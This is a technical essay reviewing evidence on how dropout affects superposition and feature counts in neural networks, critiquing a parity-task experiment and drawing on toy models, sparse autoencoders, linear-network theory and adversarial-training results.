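The direction of the effect is fairly convincing, because F fell across the whole range of dropout rates. Adversarial training raised F in some of the same paper's experiments, so F does not fall every time training gets harder. But the dropout experiment covers only one small artificial task, and Bereska and colleagues call it a "preliminary, exploratory analysis" meant to generate hypotheses. In the heading of their dropout section, they state that dropout reduces features "through redundant encoding", but in the text they only propose this explanation.

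The text also doesn't report ψ for these networks. A drop in F reduces superposition only if the layer started with more effective features than units, and three parity tasks may not require that many.

### Two ways to compute parity

One way to solve a task is to count. Let s be the number of ones among its four bits. Four hidden units can compute s, s − 1, s − 2 and s − 3, with the ReLU replacing negative values by zero. If u_1 to u_4 are their outputs, then

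u_1 − 2u_2 + 2u_3 − 2u_4

is 1 when s is odd and 0 when it is even. A large negative contribution from the selection bits can silence these units whenever another task is active. Three tasks then need 12 units, so even the narrowest network has enough.

A network can also compute the parity of four bits by recognising patterns. Eight of the sixteen possible patterns have an odd number of ones. The network can use a separate unit to detect each of these eight. Each unit outputs 1 for its own pattern and 0 for all other inputs, and the network adds up the outputs. Three such tasks need 24 units, which fit into a layer of 32 but not into one of 16.

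Both networks solve all three tasks perfectly. If the SAE has one entry per unit, however, F is 8 for the counting network and 24 for the pattern network. (It is 8 and not 12 because u_1 is active far more often, and more strongly, than u_4.)

The counting network also tolerates dropout much less well than the pattern network. It subtracts large outputs from one another, so losing a single unit can make the answer wrong. At p = 0.5, dropout adds an average variance of 15 to its output, although the two possible answers differ by only 1. In the pattern network, at most one unit is active at a time, and the average variance is 0.5. With 128 units, the network can hold five copies of each detector, which reduces the variance to 0.1.

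Dropout could therefore raise F in a wide enough network by making it switch from counting to recognising patterns. The measured fall in F suggests that no such switch dominated the results, but trained networks may use other solutions, or mixtures of several. If a network changed its solution, its F could fall without the network losing anything it needed. Checking whether this happened would require looking at what the hidden units respond to, which Bereska and colleagues do not report.

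### Features that the network never learned

Accuracy fell along with F, so some networks may lack features because they failed to learn part of the task, rather than because there was too little capacity to represent those features alongside others.

Parity is particularly hard for a network trained with dropout. Knowing three of the four bits gives no information about the answer, so the network has to combine all four. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, proved that dropout acts most strongly on interactions among many variables. It multiplies the effective learning rate for an interaction among k variables by (1 − p)^k, the probability that all of them survive the mask. With four variables, the factor is 1/16 at p = 0.5 and 1/10,000 at p = 0.9.

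When dropout acts on hidden units, k is the number of hidden units that must work together, not the number of input bits. The counting solution needs four units at once, while each pattern detector works alone, so the slowdown depends on which solution the network is learning. Lengerich and colleagues also left out the usual rescaling of the surviving units. With rescaling, the average update for a simple product of variables stays the same size, but only a fraction (1 − p)^k of the steps contribute to it, so it is noisier.

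In one experiment, they added k random numbers to each document in a text classification task, along with a new class that was correct only if all k numbers exceeded 0.5. The best dropout rate was 0.375 for one number, 0.25 for two and 0.125 for three. They also found that stopping training early strengthens the effect, because networks learn simple functions first and dropout further delays the complex ones. Bereska and colleagues trained all their networks for the same 300 passes, so those with high dropout rates may have needed more training.

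Networks also tend to learn each parity task abruptly. Michaud and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 500 hidden units on 500 tasks of three bits each. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different tasks. Each task also had a rough minimum width below which networks did not learn it. Michaud and colleagues do not mention dropout, but if it leaves a narrow network with too few reliable units, the network might fail to learn an entire task.

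Accuracy on each task separately would show whether this happened. A network that has not learned a task gets half its answers right by chance. With three equally frequent tasks, failing to learn one gives 83% overall accuracy, and failing to learn two gives 67%. If accuracy instead fell evenly on all three, the network had probably learned them but computed them less reliably.

Comparing networks with the same accuracy could remove the confound, for example by training those with dropout for longer or stopping the others earlier. A more decisive test would start with a network that has learned all three tasks without dropout and then turn dropout on. Any feature that then disappeared would be one the network had already learned.

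The comparison also needs a baseline value of F from untrained networks. Shi and colleagues note that a linear probe can read many properties of the input from a network that has never been trained, so failing to learn a task doesn't reduce F to zero and may not reduce it at all. Without this baseline, it is hard to estimate how much of the fall in F could come from unlearned tasks.

### A fixed penalty on weaker activations

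F could also fall because the SAE misses weak features that the network still represents. The penalty β Σ|z_i| shrinks every strength that the SAE reports. Suppose the dictionary entries have length one and are at right angles, and feature i has strength x_i in the layer. The loss for that entry is then (x_i − z_i)² + βz_i, which is smallest at

z_i = x_i − β/2,

or at zero if x_i is below β/2. At β = 0.1, the SAE subtracts 0.05 from every active feature and leaves out any that is weaker than that.

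The appendix by Bereska and colleagues gives a different formula, which divides the strength by β. If that were right, β would cancel out of the shares, and the size of the activations would not matter. The formula seems mistaken, because minimising the loss leads to a subtraction rather than a division, and subtraction affects weak features more.

For example, a network might represent four features that are active equally often, with strengths of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The table shows F when all four are at their original strength, at half of it and at a quarter.

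| Strength | F without a penalty | F at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Half | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Quarter | 3.6 | 1.9 |

The network represents the same four features in the same proportions each time, and the next layer could restore their original strength with larger weights. Yet F falls by over 40%, close to the largest reduction in the parity experiment.

This bias could also make narrow networks look more sensitive to dropout. If individual units have similar activations at every width, the strength of a feature spread over the whole layer is proportional to √h. Such a feature is 2.8 times as strong in a layer of 128 units as in one of 16, so a fixed β affects it less. If the strengths in the table belong to the narrow layer, halving them lowers F by 18%, while halving the strengths of the same features in the wide layer lowers F by 2%.

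Bereska and colleagues do not report how dropout changed the activations, which determines whether this happened. Srivastava and colleagues found that dropout lowered average activations in their autoencoders. In a parity network, dropout could instead raise them, and the penalty would then hide part of a real loss of features.

Other researchers have taken steps to avoid such problems. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues changed the SAE's design to counter the biases that the penalty introduces. A method published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread multiplies each set of activations by a constant before training the SAE, so that the activation vectors have an average length of √h. This is meant to give the sparsity coefficient the same meaning for transformers of different sizes. The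 appendix by Bereska and colleagues describes no such step for the parity networks.

This rescaling would make different dropout rates comparable at a given width. However, √h may be the wrong target for comparing widths on this task, because wide and narrow networks have the same three tasks to represent and the features would still be stronger in the wide ones. Rescaling all layers to the same average length would avoid that.

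Dictionary size also differs between the widths. With four entries per unit, it grows from 64 entries for the narrowest network to 512 for a width of 128. Bereska and colleagues showed that F levels off as the dictionary grows, but they tested this only on networks with 64 units. They advise comparing networks under identical SAE settings, but they did so only across dropout rates, not across widths. The comparison of widths is more reliable if it uses the percentage by which F falls within each width, but even that assumes the SAEs work equally well on narrow and wide layers. One could check this by using the same dictionary size throughout and reporting the reconstruction error for every width and dropout rate.

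### Redundancy and pruning

Even if dropout did reduce the number of features, the experiment doesn't show that redundancy was the reason. Bereska and colleagues did not measure how many units each feature occupied, and this can't be inferred from F. Rotating all the features together can change how many units each one occupies, but F stays the same because an ideal SAE can rotate its dictionary to match. The capacity C_i in the theory of Scherlis and colleagues also stays the same under such a rotation.

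The obvious remedy is to remove units from the trained networks, as Morcos and colleagues did, and measure how much of each feature survives. If redundancy causes the loss of features, networks that spread each feature over more units should represent fewer features. It would also help to compare dropout with other changes to training that reduce accuracy by the same amount without encouraging redundancy. Early stopping and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) are two candidates. Lengerich and colleagues found that neither specifically suppresses interactions among many variables.

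The proposal that networks prune their "less essential features" has even less support. The description of the experiment does not indicate that any of the three tasks was more frequent or more important than the others. Some features within a task may matter more, but Bereska and colleagues did not identify any of the features that disappeared, so nobody knows whether those were the least useful.

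Shi and colleagues raise a related objection to using F to measure how a network allocates its capacity. F depends on the entries of a fitted SAE, whereas C_i depends on the network's actual feature directions. They argue that one has to rule out errors in how the SAE recovers the features before interpreting a change in F as a change in allocation. Their objection concerns the paper's results on adversarial training, but it applies equally to dropout.

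The original version of the parity task would allow a better test of pruning, because its tasks are not equally frequent. Michaud and colleagues made the frequency of task i proportional to i^−1.4, so the first task is about 25 times as common as the tenth. If networks drop the least useful features first, dropout should remove the rarest tasks and leave the common ones. But they also found that networks learn the tasks roughly in order of frequency, so a poorly trained network would lack the rare tasks too. The test therefore has to start with networks that have already learned the rare tasks.

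One could find out which features disappear by training probes for known properties, such as each input bit and the parity of each group of four. Another option is to train a single SAE jointly on networks with and without dropout, so that both share one dictionary. Bereska and colleagues suggest using joint SAEs to compare networks with and without adversarial training, which could reveal whether a network has lost features or replaced them.

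The paper by Bereska and colleagues appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and its dropout experiment seems to have no published replication. Repeating the experiment would take little compute, since the largest network has only a few thousand weights, and most of these controls need only additional measurements on the same networks.

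## Tests on models whose features are known

Bereska and colleagues had to estimate the number of features in their parity networks with an SAE, which can miss weak features or split one feature into several. In an artificial task, the experimenter can choose the features and look for them directly in the weights. Gorton and Lewis (2025) note in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that measuring superposition exactly requires knowing the true features, which is possible in toy models but not in real ones.

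### From a pentagon to two pairs

Two small, informal sets of experiments add dropout to the hidden layer of the toy model introduced by Elhage and colleagues. The results are mostly plots rather than numbers, but the feature vectors w_i can be inspected directly. Without dropout, the version with two hidden units and five features of unequal importance represents four features as two opposite pairs, then all five as a pentagon once the features are sparse enough. With dropout at p = 0.4, it keeps the two pairs however sparse the features are, and each pair lies along the axis of a single unit.

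Losing a unit does more harm to the pentagon than to an arrangement in which each pair of features has its own unit. In that arrangement, a dropped unit erases one pair and leaves the other untouched. In a pentagon, dropout can also make one feature look like another. If one corner points along the second unit's axis and that unit drops out, an active lower feature reads at 0.35 of its strength before rescaling, while its inactive neighbour reads at 0.56.

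A rough calculation assumes that all five features are equally important and only one is active at a time, with a value of 1. Without dropout, the pentagon recovers every feature exactly, while the two pairs leave out the fifth and have an average squared error of 0.20. At p = 0.4, the error is about 0.46 for the best pentagon and 0.52 for the pairs, so dropout removes about 70% of the pentagon's advantage. The rest can easily disappear if the fifth feature is unimportant or if several features are often active together, which increases interference in the pentagon.

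A larger model, with 20 features and five hidden units, behaves similarly when its features are sparse. With dropout at p = 0.4, it has less superposition, uses more dimensions per feature, and is less accurate than without dropout. Longer training does not close the accuracy gap. At p = 0.15, accuracy and superposition both fall between their values at p = 0.4 and without dropout.

Poor accuracy could itself explain lower superposition, so the experiments include a control model trained without dropout, and only until it performed as badly as the dropout model. The control still had much more superposition than the dropout model. Aly half-trained model may differ from a fully trained one in other ways, but this result makes it unlikely that dropout reduces superposition simply by making the model worse. The parity experiment by Bereska and colleagues lacks such a control.

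### Weak features and misleading counts

When features are dense and differ in importance, dropout instead causes the model to weakly represent minor features that it would otherwise ignore. This happens even in purely linear models.

Part of the reason is that dropout disturbs the hidden units but not the output biases. Without dropout, a dense feature with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and its own hidden unit has a vector of length 1 and a bias of zero. At p = 0.4, the best squared length is only 0.27, and a bias of 0.36 makes up the rest of the feature's average value. Interference between two features depends on the lengths of both vectors, so when the vectors of the major features are shorter, adding minor features causes less interference.

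Minor features can also reduce dropout noise. Dense features have a positive mean, which makes a unit's average output large, and the noise grows with the square of the output. Adding a minor feature in the opposite direction brings the mean output closer to zero. Suppose a model has one unit for two dense features, the second half as important as the first. Without dropout, the best model represents only the first. At p = 0.4, the best model represents both in opposite directions, with squared lengths of about 0.37 and 0.22, and its loss is 16% lower than if it represented only the first.

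In this calculation, the reduction in noise is proportional to the length of the minor feature's vector, while the added error is proportional to the square of that length. A sufficiently weak representation is therefore always worthwhile. This may explain why features appear gradually in models with dropout, whereas Elhage and colleagues found sharp transitions between ignoring a feature and representing it. The calculation does not explain why the experiments showed weak representation in the dense case only when importance varied.

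Partly represented features are hard to count. The experiments used a common measure, dimensions per feature, which divides the width h by the sum of the squared lengths |w_i|². That sum equals the number of features only if every vector has length 0 or 1. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, counts every vector longer than 0.01, so even a barely represented feature counts in full. Guo and colleagues use a participation ratio, which counts weaker features partially and is commonly written as (Σ|w_i|²)² / Σ|w_i|⁴. The table applies all three measures to invented layers of five units.

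| Feature vectors | Longer than 0.01 | Dimensions per feature | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of length 1 | 5 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| Five of squared length 0.6 | 5 | 1.67 | 5.0 |
| Five of length 0.8, eight of length 0.5 | 13 | 0.96 | 10.6 |

The second row matters most for dropout. At p = 0.4, the best squared length for a rare feature with its own unit is 0.6, so dropout can raise the dimensions per feature by two thirds without removing any features or changing any angles. With dense features, the experiments found that dropout lowered the dimensions per feature, probably because many weak vectors added to the total squared length. The absence of the pentagon is better evidence for reduced superposition than either of these changes, because it is a change in the feature directions.

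### Features on single units

Without dropout, the toy model has no preferred orientation, because rotating all the feature directions together changes neither WᵀW nor the output. Dropout breaks this symmetry because it acts on individual units. The unit axes then become special directions, which interpretability researchers call a privileged basis.

One set of experiments measured the orientation of many trained models by the direction of their longest feature vector. The features were equally important, and each was active 20% of the time. With two hidden units and no dropout, the directions were spread evenly around the circle. The directions avoided the unit axes at low dropout rates and lined up with the axes at rates above about 50%. Larger models also became aligned only above about 50%. With dense features, the effect was much weaker or absent. The threshold varies, since the five-feature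 model with unequal importance was already aligned at p = 0.4.

Alignment with single units does not contradict the theory that dropout spreads features. A feature on a single unit does vanish whenever that unit drops out, but these layers have no spare units, and rotating the features of a full layer does not lower the total noise. Rotation also fails to lower the total noise when two units hold two opposite pairs of features, with one feature active at a time and no biases. Spreading a feature across both units makes its own reading less noisy, but adds an equal amount of noise through false readings of the other pair.

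Smaller effects then decide the orientation. If features from both pairs are active, losing a unit can make the model's estimate of one of them negative. The ReLU replaces the negative value with zero, which reduces the error. This happens only when features lie off the axes, so it favours diagonal directions. The biases favour alignment with the axes. When a unit drops out, the output depends more on its bias, so higher dropout rates favour larger biases. A positive bias adds to any false reading, and features aligned with the axes avoid false readings. This could explain why features first avoid the axes and then line up with them, although a rough estimate puts the switch at a dropout rate nearer 20% than 50%.

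Alignment in a full layer therefore does not rule out spreading in a wide one. A toy model with more units than features would be a better test. But the aligned models do show that dropout can reduce the number of features without any redundancy. With dropout, the five-feature model represents four features instead of five, and each of the four relies on one unit. The fifth is absent because dropout increases the loss from overlapping directions, not because copies of other features take up capacity.

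Dropout does not reliably make units more polysemantic either. For the bachelor's thesis *Influence of Pruning on Polysemanticity in Artificial Neural Networks*, Plettscher trained networks on six artificial tasks with 16 to 128 known features. Every hidden layer had at least as many units as there were features. Plettscher roughly estimated the number of features each unit represented by dividing its total sensitivity to all features by its largest sensitivity to any one feature. This number usually moved in the same direction during training with and without dropout. In one task, however, it rose by about 6% without dropout and fell by about 19% at p = 0.5. These are changes during training rather than differences between the finished networks, so they are only weak evidence against the idea that redundancy makes units polysemantic.

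### Which features disappear

In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) measured redundancy and the loss of a known feature in the same networks. Each network had two input bits and two hidden layers of ten units. In the COPY task, it had to output the first bit and ignore the second. In the XOR task, it had to output whether the bits differed, so it needed both.

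Information is redundant if several units each provide it separately, and synergistic if it is available only from units taken together. As the dropout rate rose from 0 to 0.5, redundancy in the hidden layers increased in both tasks. The COPY networks also lost information about the irrelevant second bit, while the XOR networks kept information about both bits. With dropout, the COPY networks kept working until more than half their units were removed, but the XOR networks remained sensitive to the loss of their most synergistic units.

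Greater redundancy accompanied fewer features in this test, as the account predicts. But ten units can easily represent two bits, so a shortage of capacity is an unlikely cause. Proca and colleagues suggest that an irrelevant input becomes a risk under dropout because the unit that normally keeps it from affecting the output may be dropped. The second bit was also useless for the task, so its loss does not show that dropout removes features that are slightly useful.

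Elimadi ran a better test of which features a network drops first, but with adversarial training, in which the network also learns from inputs altered to increase its loss. The toy model had 100 features and 20 hidden units. Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels. A normally trained model dropped none at the two highest levels, 0.88 and 0.90.

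The result shows that a disturbance during training can remove weak features that the layer would otherwise have room for. However, leaving out a weak feature adds only 1/900 as much squared error as leaving out a strong one, and at a sparsity of 0.90 the alterations were roughly five times as large as a weak feature's value. Elimadi calls the weak features non-robust, but they were also by far the least important, so the experiment cannot show which of these properties explains their removal. Nobody seems to have run the same test with dropout. That test would need features whose strength decreases more gradually.

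### Units that never specialize

A layer can also represent fewer distinct features because its units never learn to distinguish them. This happens under strong dropout in the networks Mori and Mignacco analysed, where a student with one hidden unit per feature learns from the outputs of a fixed teacher.

Early in training, the student reaches a plateau on which every unit overlaps equally with every feature. Without dropout, small differences between the units then grow until each unit specializes mainly in one feature. Mori and Mignacco calculated how a small disturbance to the plateau would develop under dropout. Above a critical dropout rate, the disturbance dies out and the units never leave the plateau. Numerical solutions of their full equations agreed closely with the predicted threshold.

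Solving their equations for a very small learning rate gives low critical dropout rates of about 0.14 for two features, 0.09 for three and 0.07 for four.

Units specialize because each is trained on the error the others leave. If one unit already covers the first feature, the remaining error pushes the other unit towards the second. This push occurs only when both units are active, which has probability (1 − p)². A unit is also pulled towards all the features whenever it is active, which has probability 1 − p. Dropout therefore weakens the push that separates the units more than the pull that draws them towards the same mixture of features.

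The exact thresholds may not apply to ordinary dropout. The student's output weights stay fixed at 1, and training does not rescale the surviving units, so each unit's activation has to grow to compensate for the dropped units. The student also has no spare units.

This differs from pruning because the student never learns the separate features, so it has none to remove. The features are also equally important, and the layer is large enough for all of them, since it learns every one when dropout is off. However, measurements taken only after training could look the same in both cases, with each unit responding to several features and the layer having fewer distinct directions.

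Turning dropout on after the units have specialized could show whether it prunes features or only prevents specialization. If it prunes features, it should remove the weak ones even at that stage. If it only prevents specialization, the units might stay specialized. Mori and Mignacco's stability calculation covers the plateau but not the specialized state, so it does not settle which would happen.

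Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, calculated the best dropout schedule for a simpler case with two student units and one feature. The schedule starts with no dropout and gradually raises the rate once the units' alignment with the feature levels off. With noisier labels, dropout starts sooner and increases faster. The units learn the feature quickly in the first phase, and dropout makes their random errors less alike in the second. Because there is only one feature, the schedule's benefit cannot come from protecting distinct features.

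The one-feature case also clearly shows spreading. With little dropout, one of the two units eventually represents the feature alone and the other becomes inactive, while with more dropout both continue to represent it. When the labels were very noisy, Mori and Mignacco found a lower test error with the shared feature at p = 0.3 than with the specialized solution at p = 0.04. When there was little noise, little or no dropout worked best.

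*Implicit regularization of dropout* provides some evidence on what happens when dropout starts late in training. In one experiment, a network with 1,000 hidden units first learned to fit a one-dimensional curve without dropout. Switching dropout on then moved the network away from that solution, and the units' input weights gathered around a few directions. Adding dropout's average penalty to the loss had the same effect, but the noise from training on only two examples at a time did not. Dropout can therefore merge directions that a network already has, at least when fewer directions are enough to fit the data. They were enough in this experiment, so the units became less varied without the network losing anything it needed for the task.

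### A task where dropout went with more features

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) examines small transformers that learn to add two numbers modulo a prime, usually 113. The networks represent the numbers as sine and cosine waves of a few frequencies and use trigonometric identities to add the numbers. Each frequency can be counted as a feature, and a Fourier transform of the output weights shows which frequencies a network uses.

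Networks trained with weight decay used two to five frequencies. When dropout replaced weight decay, three networks trained at p = 0.2 used eight or nine, and three trained at p = 0.5 used five to seven. These results don't show the effect of dropout alone, because removing weight decay could itself have increased the number of frequencies. Networks with neither did not learn to generalize, so they could not serve as a baseline. The two dropout rates are also hard to compare, because the networks trained at p = 0.2 had higher test losses and their frequencies explained less of the output. Some of those frequencies may have been left over from unfinished learning.

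Still, dropout could plausibly increase the number of features here. Every frequency provides evidence for the same answer, so when dropout disturbs one, the network can still get the right number from the others. It can therefore become more robust by adding frequencies instead of spreading a single frequency over more units. The paper also mentions the need for redundancy as a possible reason why the networks trained with dropout had less sparse frequency patterns. In the toy model of superposition, by contrast, every feature has its own output, so no feature can replace another.

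## Why narrow networks lose more features than wide ones

In the parity experiment, dropout lowered the feature count F sharply in narrow networks and less in wide ones. Theory predicts the same pattern for linear networks with one hidden layer. In these networks, dropout reduces the strength of every surviving feature by the same amount, t, and removes any feature no stronger than t. The dropout factor λ and the width h affect t only through their ratio, λ/h, so doubling the width exactly offsets doubling λ.

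### How much width a feature needs

Rearranging the result of Mianjy and colleagues gives the width that each feature needs. If σ_1, σ_2, … are the strengths in decreasing order and the layer has at least j units, feature j survives when

h/λ > (σ_1/σ_j − 1) + (σ_2/σ_j − 1) + … + (σ_{j−1}/σ_j − 1).

Each term measures how much stronger another feature is than feature j. In the earlier example, eight features each had 0.7 times the strength of the one before. From the strongest feature to the weakest, the right-hand side is 0, 0.4, 1.5, 3.4, 6.5, 11.5, 19.0 and 30.1. The layer therefore needs 31 units to keep all eight features at p = 0.5, where λ is 1, and 272 units at p = 0.9, where λ is 9.

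The table shows how many of the eight features survive at four widths.

| Width h | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 32 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 64 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 128 | 8 | 8 | 6 |

A layer of 16 units at p = 0.5 has the same λ/h as one of 64 units at p = 0.8, so the two keep the same six features at the same strengths. Wider layers also keep features at greater strength, which the feature counts don't show. At p = 0.5, the weakest feature keeps only 5% of its original strength in a layer of 32 units, compared with 47% in a layer of 64 and 72% in a layer of 128.

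Wide layers lose fewer features because they have spare units in which to store copies. If eight features share 128 units evenly, each gets sixteen units, and at p = 0.5 all sixteen drop out together in one step out of 65,536 on average. In a 16-unit layer, each feature gets two units, and both drop out in one step out of four. The extra copies in the wide layer don't displace other features, because the task has only eight. But having more units than features isn't always enough, since the 16-unit layer has twice as many and still loses two features.

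Very narrow layers are an exception. With four units and no dropout, the network represents only the four strongest features, and at p = 0.5 it still represents all four, though more weakly. Even without dropout, the layer was too narrow to represent the features that dropout would have removed. In this example, dropout at p = 0.5 removes the most features in layers of 8 to 11 units, where the number of features represented falls from eight to five.

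A deeper network needs wider layers to keep the dropout penalty the same. Under the lower bound that Mianjy and Arora proved for this penalty in deep linear networks, four hidden layers at p = 0.5 need about 65 units each to match the penalty of a single hidden layer of 16 units.

### The old sizing rule

Srivastava and colleagues recommended a width of at least h_0/(1 − p), where h_0 is the best width without dropout and p is the dropout rate. At that minimum, an average of h_0 units stay active. Because λ = p/(1 − p), λ/h equals p/h_0 at this width, which still grows with the dropout rate but never exceeds 1/h_0.

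The two requirements call for similar increases in width at high dropout rates but very different ones at low rates. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the width under the sizing rule, while keeping λ/h constant takes 2.25 times the width. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only an eighth under the sizing rule, but keeping λ/h constant again takes 2.25 times the width.

The next table applies the rule to the eight-feature example, starting from the eight units that are enough without dropout.

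| Dropout rate | Width under the rule | Features kept | Width needed to keep all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 6 | 31 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 5 | 121 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 5 | 272 |

The rule prevents a collapse, since at least five features remain at any dropout rate, but weak features can still be lost. It accounts for the average number of active units but not for the noise caused by randomly selecting which units are active.

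When Srivastava and colleagues varied the dropout rate p on MNIST with the width fixed, the test error was flat between p = 0.2 and p = 0.6 and rose on either side. They then varied the width as well, to keep an average of 256 units active in each of the first two layers and 512 in the third. This lowered the error at p = 0.9 by a percentage point, but the error still depended on the dropout rate and was lowest at about p = 0.4. This is expected if λ/h matters, because λ/h more than doubles between p = 0.4 and p = 0.9 in this series.

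Noisy weight updates seem a more likely cause of the high error at p = 0.9 than lost features. In a linear network with three layers of 2,048 units, the penalty at its lower bound would remove only features weaker than about 1.3% of the total strength of the surviving features. In the wider network, this threshold would fall to 0.9%. Losing features this weak probably doesn't explain most of a whole percentage point of error.

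### Copies without dropout

Wide networks can also develop copies of features when trained without dropout. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, trained image classifiers of different widths and then kept only a random subset of the units in the last hidden layer, without retraining the remaining weights. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 512 units in that layer, about 100 random units were enough to classify nearly all the training images correctly. A linear map from those units also predicted the activations of the whole layer almost perfectly, and the small remaining errors behaved like independent noise.

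Doimo and colleagues called such subsets clones. By this measure, the 512-unit layer contains about five. A clone had about 50 units when the task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and about 200 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. As they widened the networks, the added units represented new features up to a critical width and repeated existing ones beyond it. The test error kept falling because the network averaged over more clones. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), a thesis, gives the same explanation for the same kind of experiment.

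The critical width gives the clearest available reason why a narrow layer loses more features to redundancy. Below that width, an additional unit would have represented a new feature, so using it for a copy means giving up that feature. Above that width, the unit would have held a copy anyway, so no feature is lost.

However, wide networks developed clones only when Doimo and colleagues used weight decay and trained until the network made no errors on the training set. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with 8,192 units in its last hidden layer, four times the usual number, still misclassified about 8% of the training images and had no clones. Even half its units were not enough to reproduce the whole layer's activations. Widening only the last layer of a narrow network didn't help either, but widening the earlier layers created redundancy in the last layer even when its width stayed the same. The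 width of one layer, which is all λ/h accounts for, may therefore be the wrong measure in a deep network.

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues compared ResNet-50 networks whose last hidden layers ranged from 2,048 units down to 8. They used networks that others had trained on ImageNet, and trained only new linear classifiers for other tasks on random subsets of those units. With 2,048 units, a classifier using a random fifth of them came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fraction needed to come that close gradually rose as the layer narrowed, reaching about 90% with 8 units.

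The amount of redundancy also depended on the new task. To keep 90% of its full accuracy, the layer could lose 90% of its 2,048 units on CIFAR-10, but only 20% of them on a set of flower photographs with 102 classes.

This network was redundant and the even wider ImageNet network of Doimo and colleagues was not, but the two studies tested for redundancy differently. Nanda and colleagues trained a new classifier for each subset of units and accepted a small loss of accuracy, while Doimo and colleagues looked for subsets that could replace the entire layer without retraining. A layer can therefore be redundant by the first test but not by the second.

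Nanda and colleagues also trained versions of the 2,048-unit network with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8 in the last hidden layer. They expected dropout to increase redundancy but found almost no change. This counts against the idea that dropout causes the redundancy, at least in wide layers. It fits the idea that a wide layer already has most of the copies of each feature that it needs to withstand dropout, and so would lose few features with dropout.

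The wide parity networks may not have had copies to begin with. Bereska and colleagues do not list weight decay, which the clones required, among the training details for these networks. Without dropout, the extra units may have been idle or held something else. Measuring the redundancy of the 128-unit networks at p = 0 would settle this.

### Adversarial training in narrow and wide networks

Bereska and colleagues studied the effect of width in more detail with adversarial training. They trained networks on inputs altered at four strengths, ε = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and fitted a straight line to F as ε increased. They then divided the slope by F at ε = 0 to make networks of different sizes comparable. A normalized slope of −1 means that F falls by a tenth of its original value for every 0.1 added to ε, and a positive slope means that F rises.

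The first set of networks had one hidden layer and classified MNIST digits. Under adversarial training, networks with 8 units lost features with either two or ten classes, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten. The change from loss to gain came somewhere between 32 and 128 units. Convolutional networks with 8 to 64 filters behaved similarly.

Across both types, the slope rose by 0.220 (± 0.037) for each unit of log width. If this is the natural logarithm, going from 8 to 512 units raises the slope by about 0.9. At ε = 0.3, this increase in slope would raise F by about 27% of its original value.

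Harder tasks had the opposite effect. Bereska and colleagues ranked tasks with two, three, five and ten classes from 1 to 4, and the slope fell by 0.745 (± 0.122) with each step. F rose to as much as twice its original value with two classes, but with ten it fell by up to 60%, mostly in the early layers. Slopes were also lower on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images harder to classify than the digits. Going from two classes to ten lowers the fitted slope by about 2.2, more than twice the effect of making the layer 64 times as wide, though this comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different sets of networks.

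Bereska and colleagues describe two regimes in the results. In the *abundance* regime, where the task is easy for the size of the network, adversarial training adds features, perhaps because the network has room for extra ones that help it resist the alterations. In the *scarcity* regime, where the task is hard or the network is small, adversarial training removes features.

The effect of width was stronger in ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, where the slope rose by 31.0 (± 2.0) per unit of log width and approached 80 in a network twice the standard width. These slopes are not comparable with those for MNIST. A slope of 80 would make F 25 times as large at ε = 0.3, but the largest reported increase in any layer is fourfold, so the alterations were probably much smaller in this experiment.

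The ResNet results also fit the two regimes less neatly. In the same network and on the same task, early layers lost up to half their features while late layers gained features. In a network a quarter of the standard width, the late layers no longer gained features, but the loss in the early layers also shrank. If narrower layers always lost more features, that loss would have grown.

Other patterns remain unexplained. With three classes, mild adversarial training raised F and strong adversarial training lowered it. Some fully connected networks had fewer features with two classes than with three, which contradicts the proposed effect of task difficulty. The parity networks were fully connected, and the statistical evidence was weaker for fully connected networks (p-values of about 0.09) than for convolutional ones (below 0.02).

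### Task demand relative to width

A layer is narrow or wide only in relation to its task. Eight units were too few to tell two digits apart under adversarial training, and 8,192 were too few for copies on ImageNet. We can make this relation exact in the linear model. Suppose a task has two features of each strength in the earlier example, sixteen in all. Every sum in the survival condition doubles, so each feature needs twice the width. At p = 0.5, a layer of 32 units keeps 12 of the 16 features, the same share that a layer of 16 units keeps on the smaller task (6 of 8). Doubling the number of features at each strength has the same effect on the share kept as halving the width or doubling λ.

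A task is demanding in this sense when it has many useful features that are much weaker than the strongest ones. The number of features alone does not determine demand, since the sums are zero when all the features are equally strong.

The networks that Bereska and colleagues have already trained could be used to test whether λ/h controls the loss of features. If it does, F should fall by the same percentage in two networks with the same λ/h, such as a parity network with 16 units at p = 0.5 and one with 64 units at p = 0.8, or one with 32 units at p = 0.2 and one with 128 units at p = 0.5. This comparison requires the sparse autoencoders to work equally well at both widths, which nobody has checked. A second test would be to train networks on three and six parity tasks, doubling the width for the larger set. Nobody has yet varied task difficulty, width and dropout together.

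Results from adversarial training support the idea that the ratio of demand to width matters, but dropout does not behave like adversarial training in every respect. In the parity experiment, F fell as the dropout rate rose, though it fell less in wider networks. Dropout did not add features at any width tested, including 128 units, where adversarial training already added them on MNIST.

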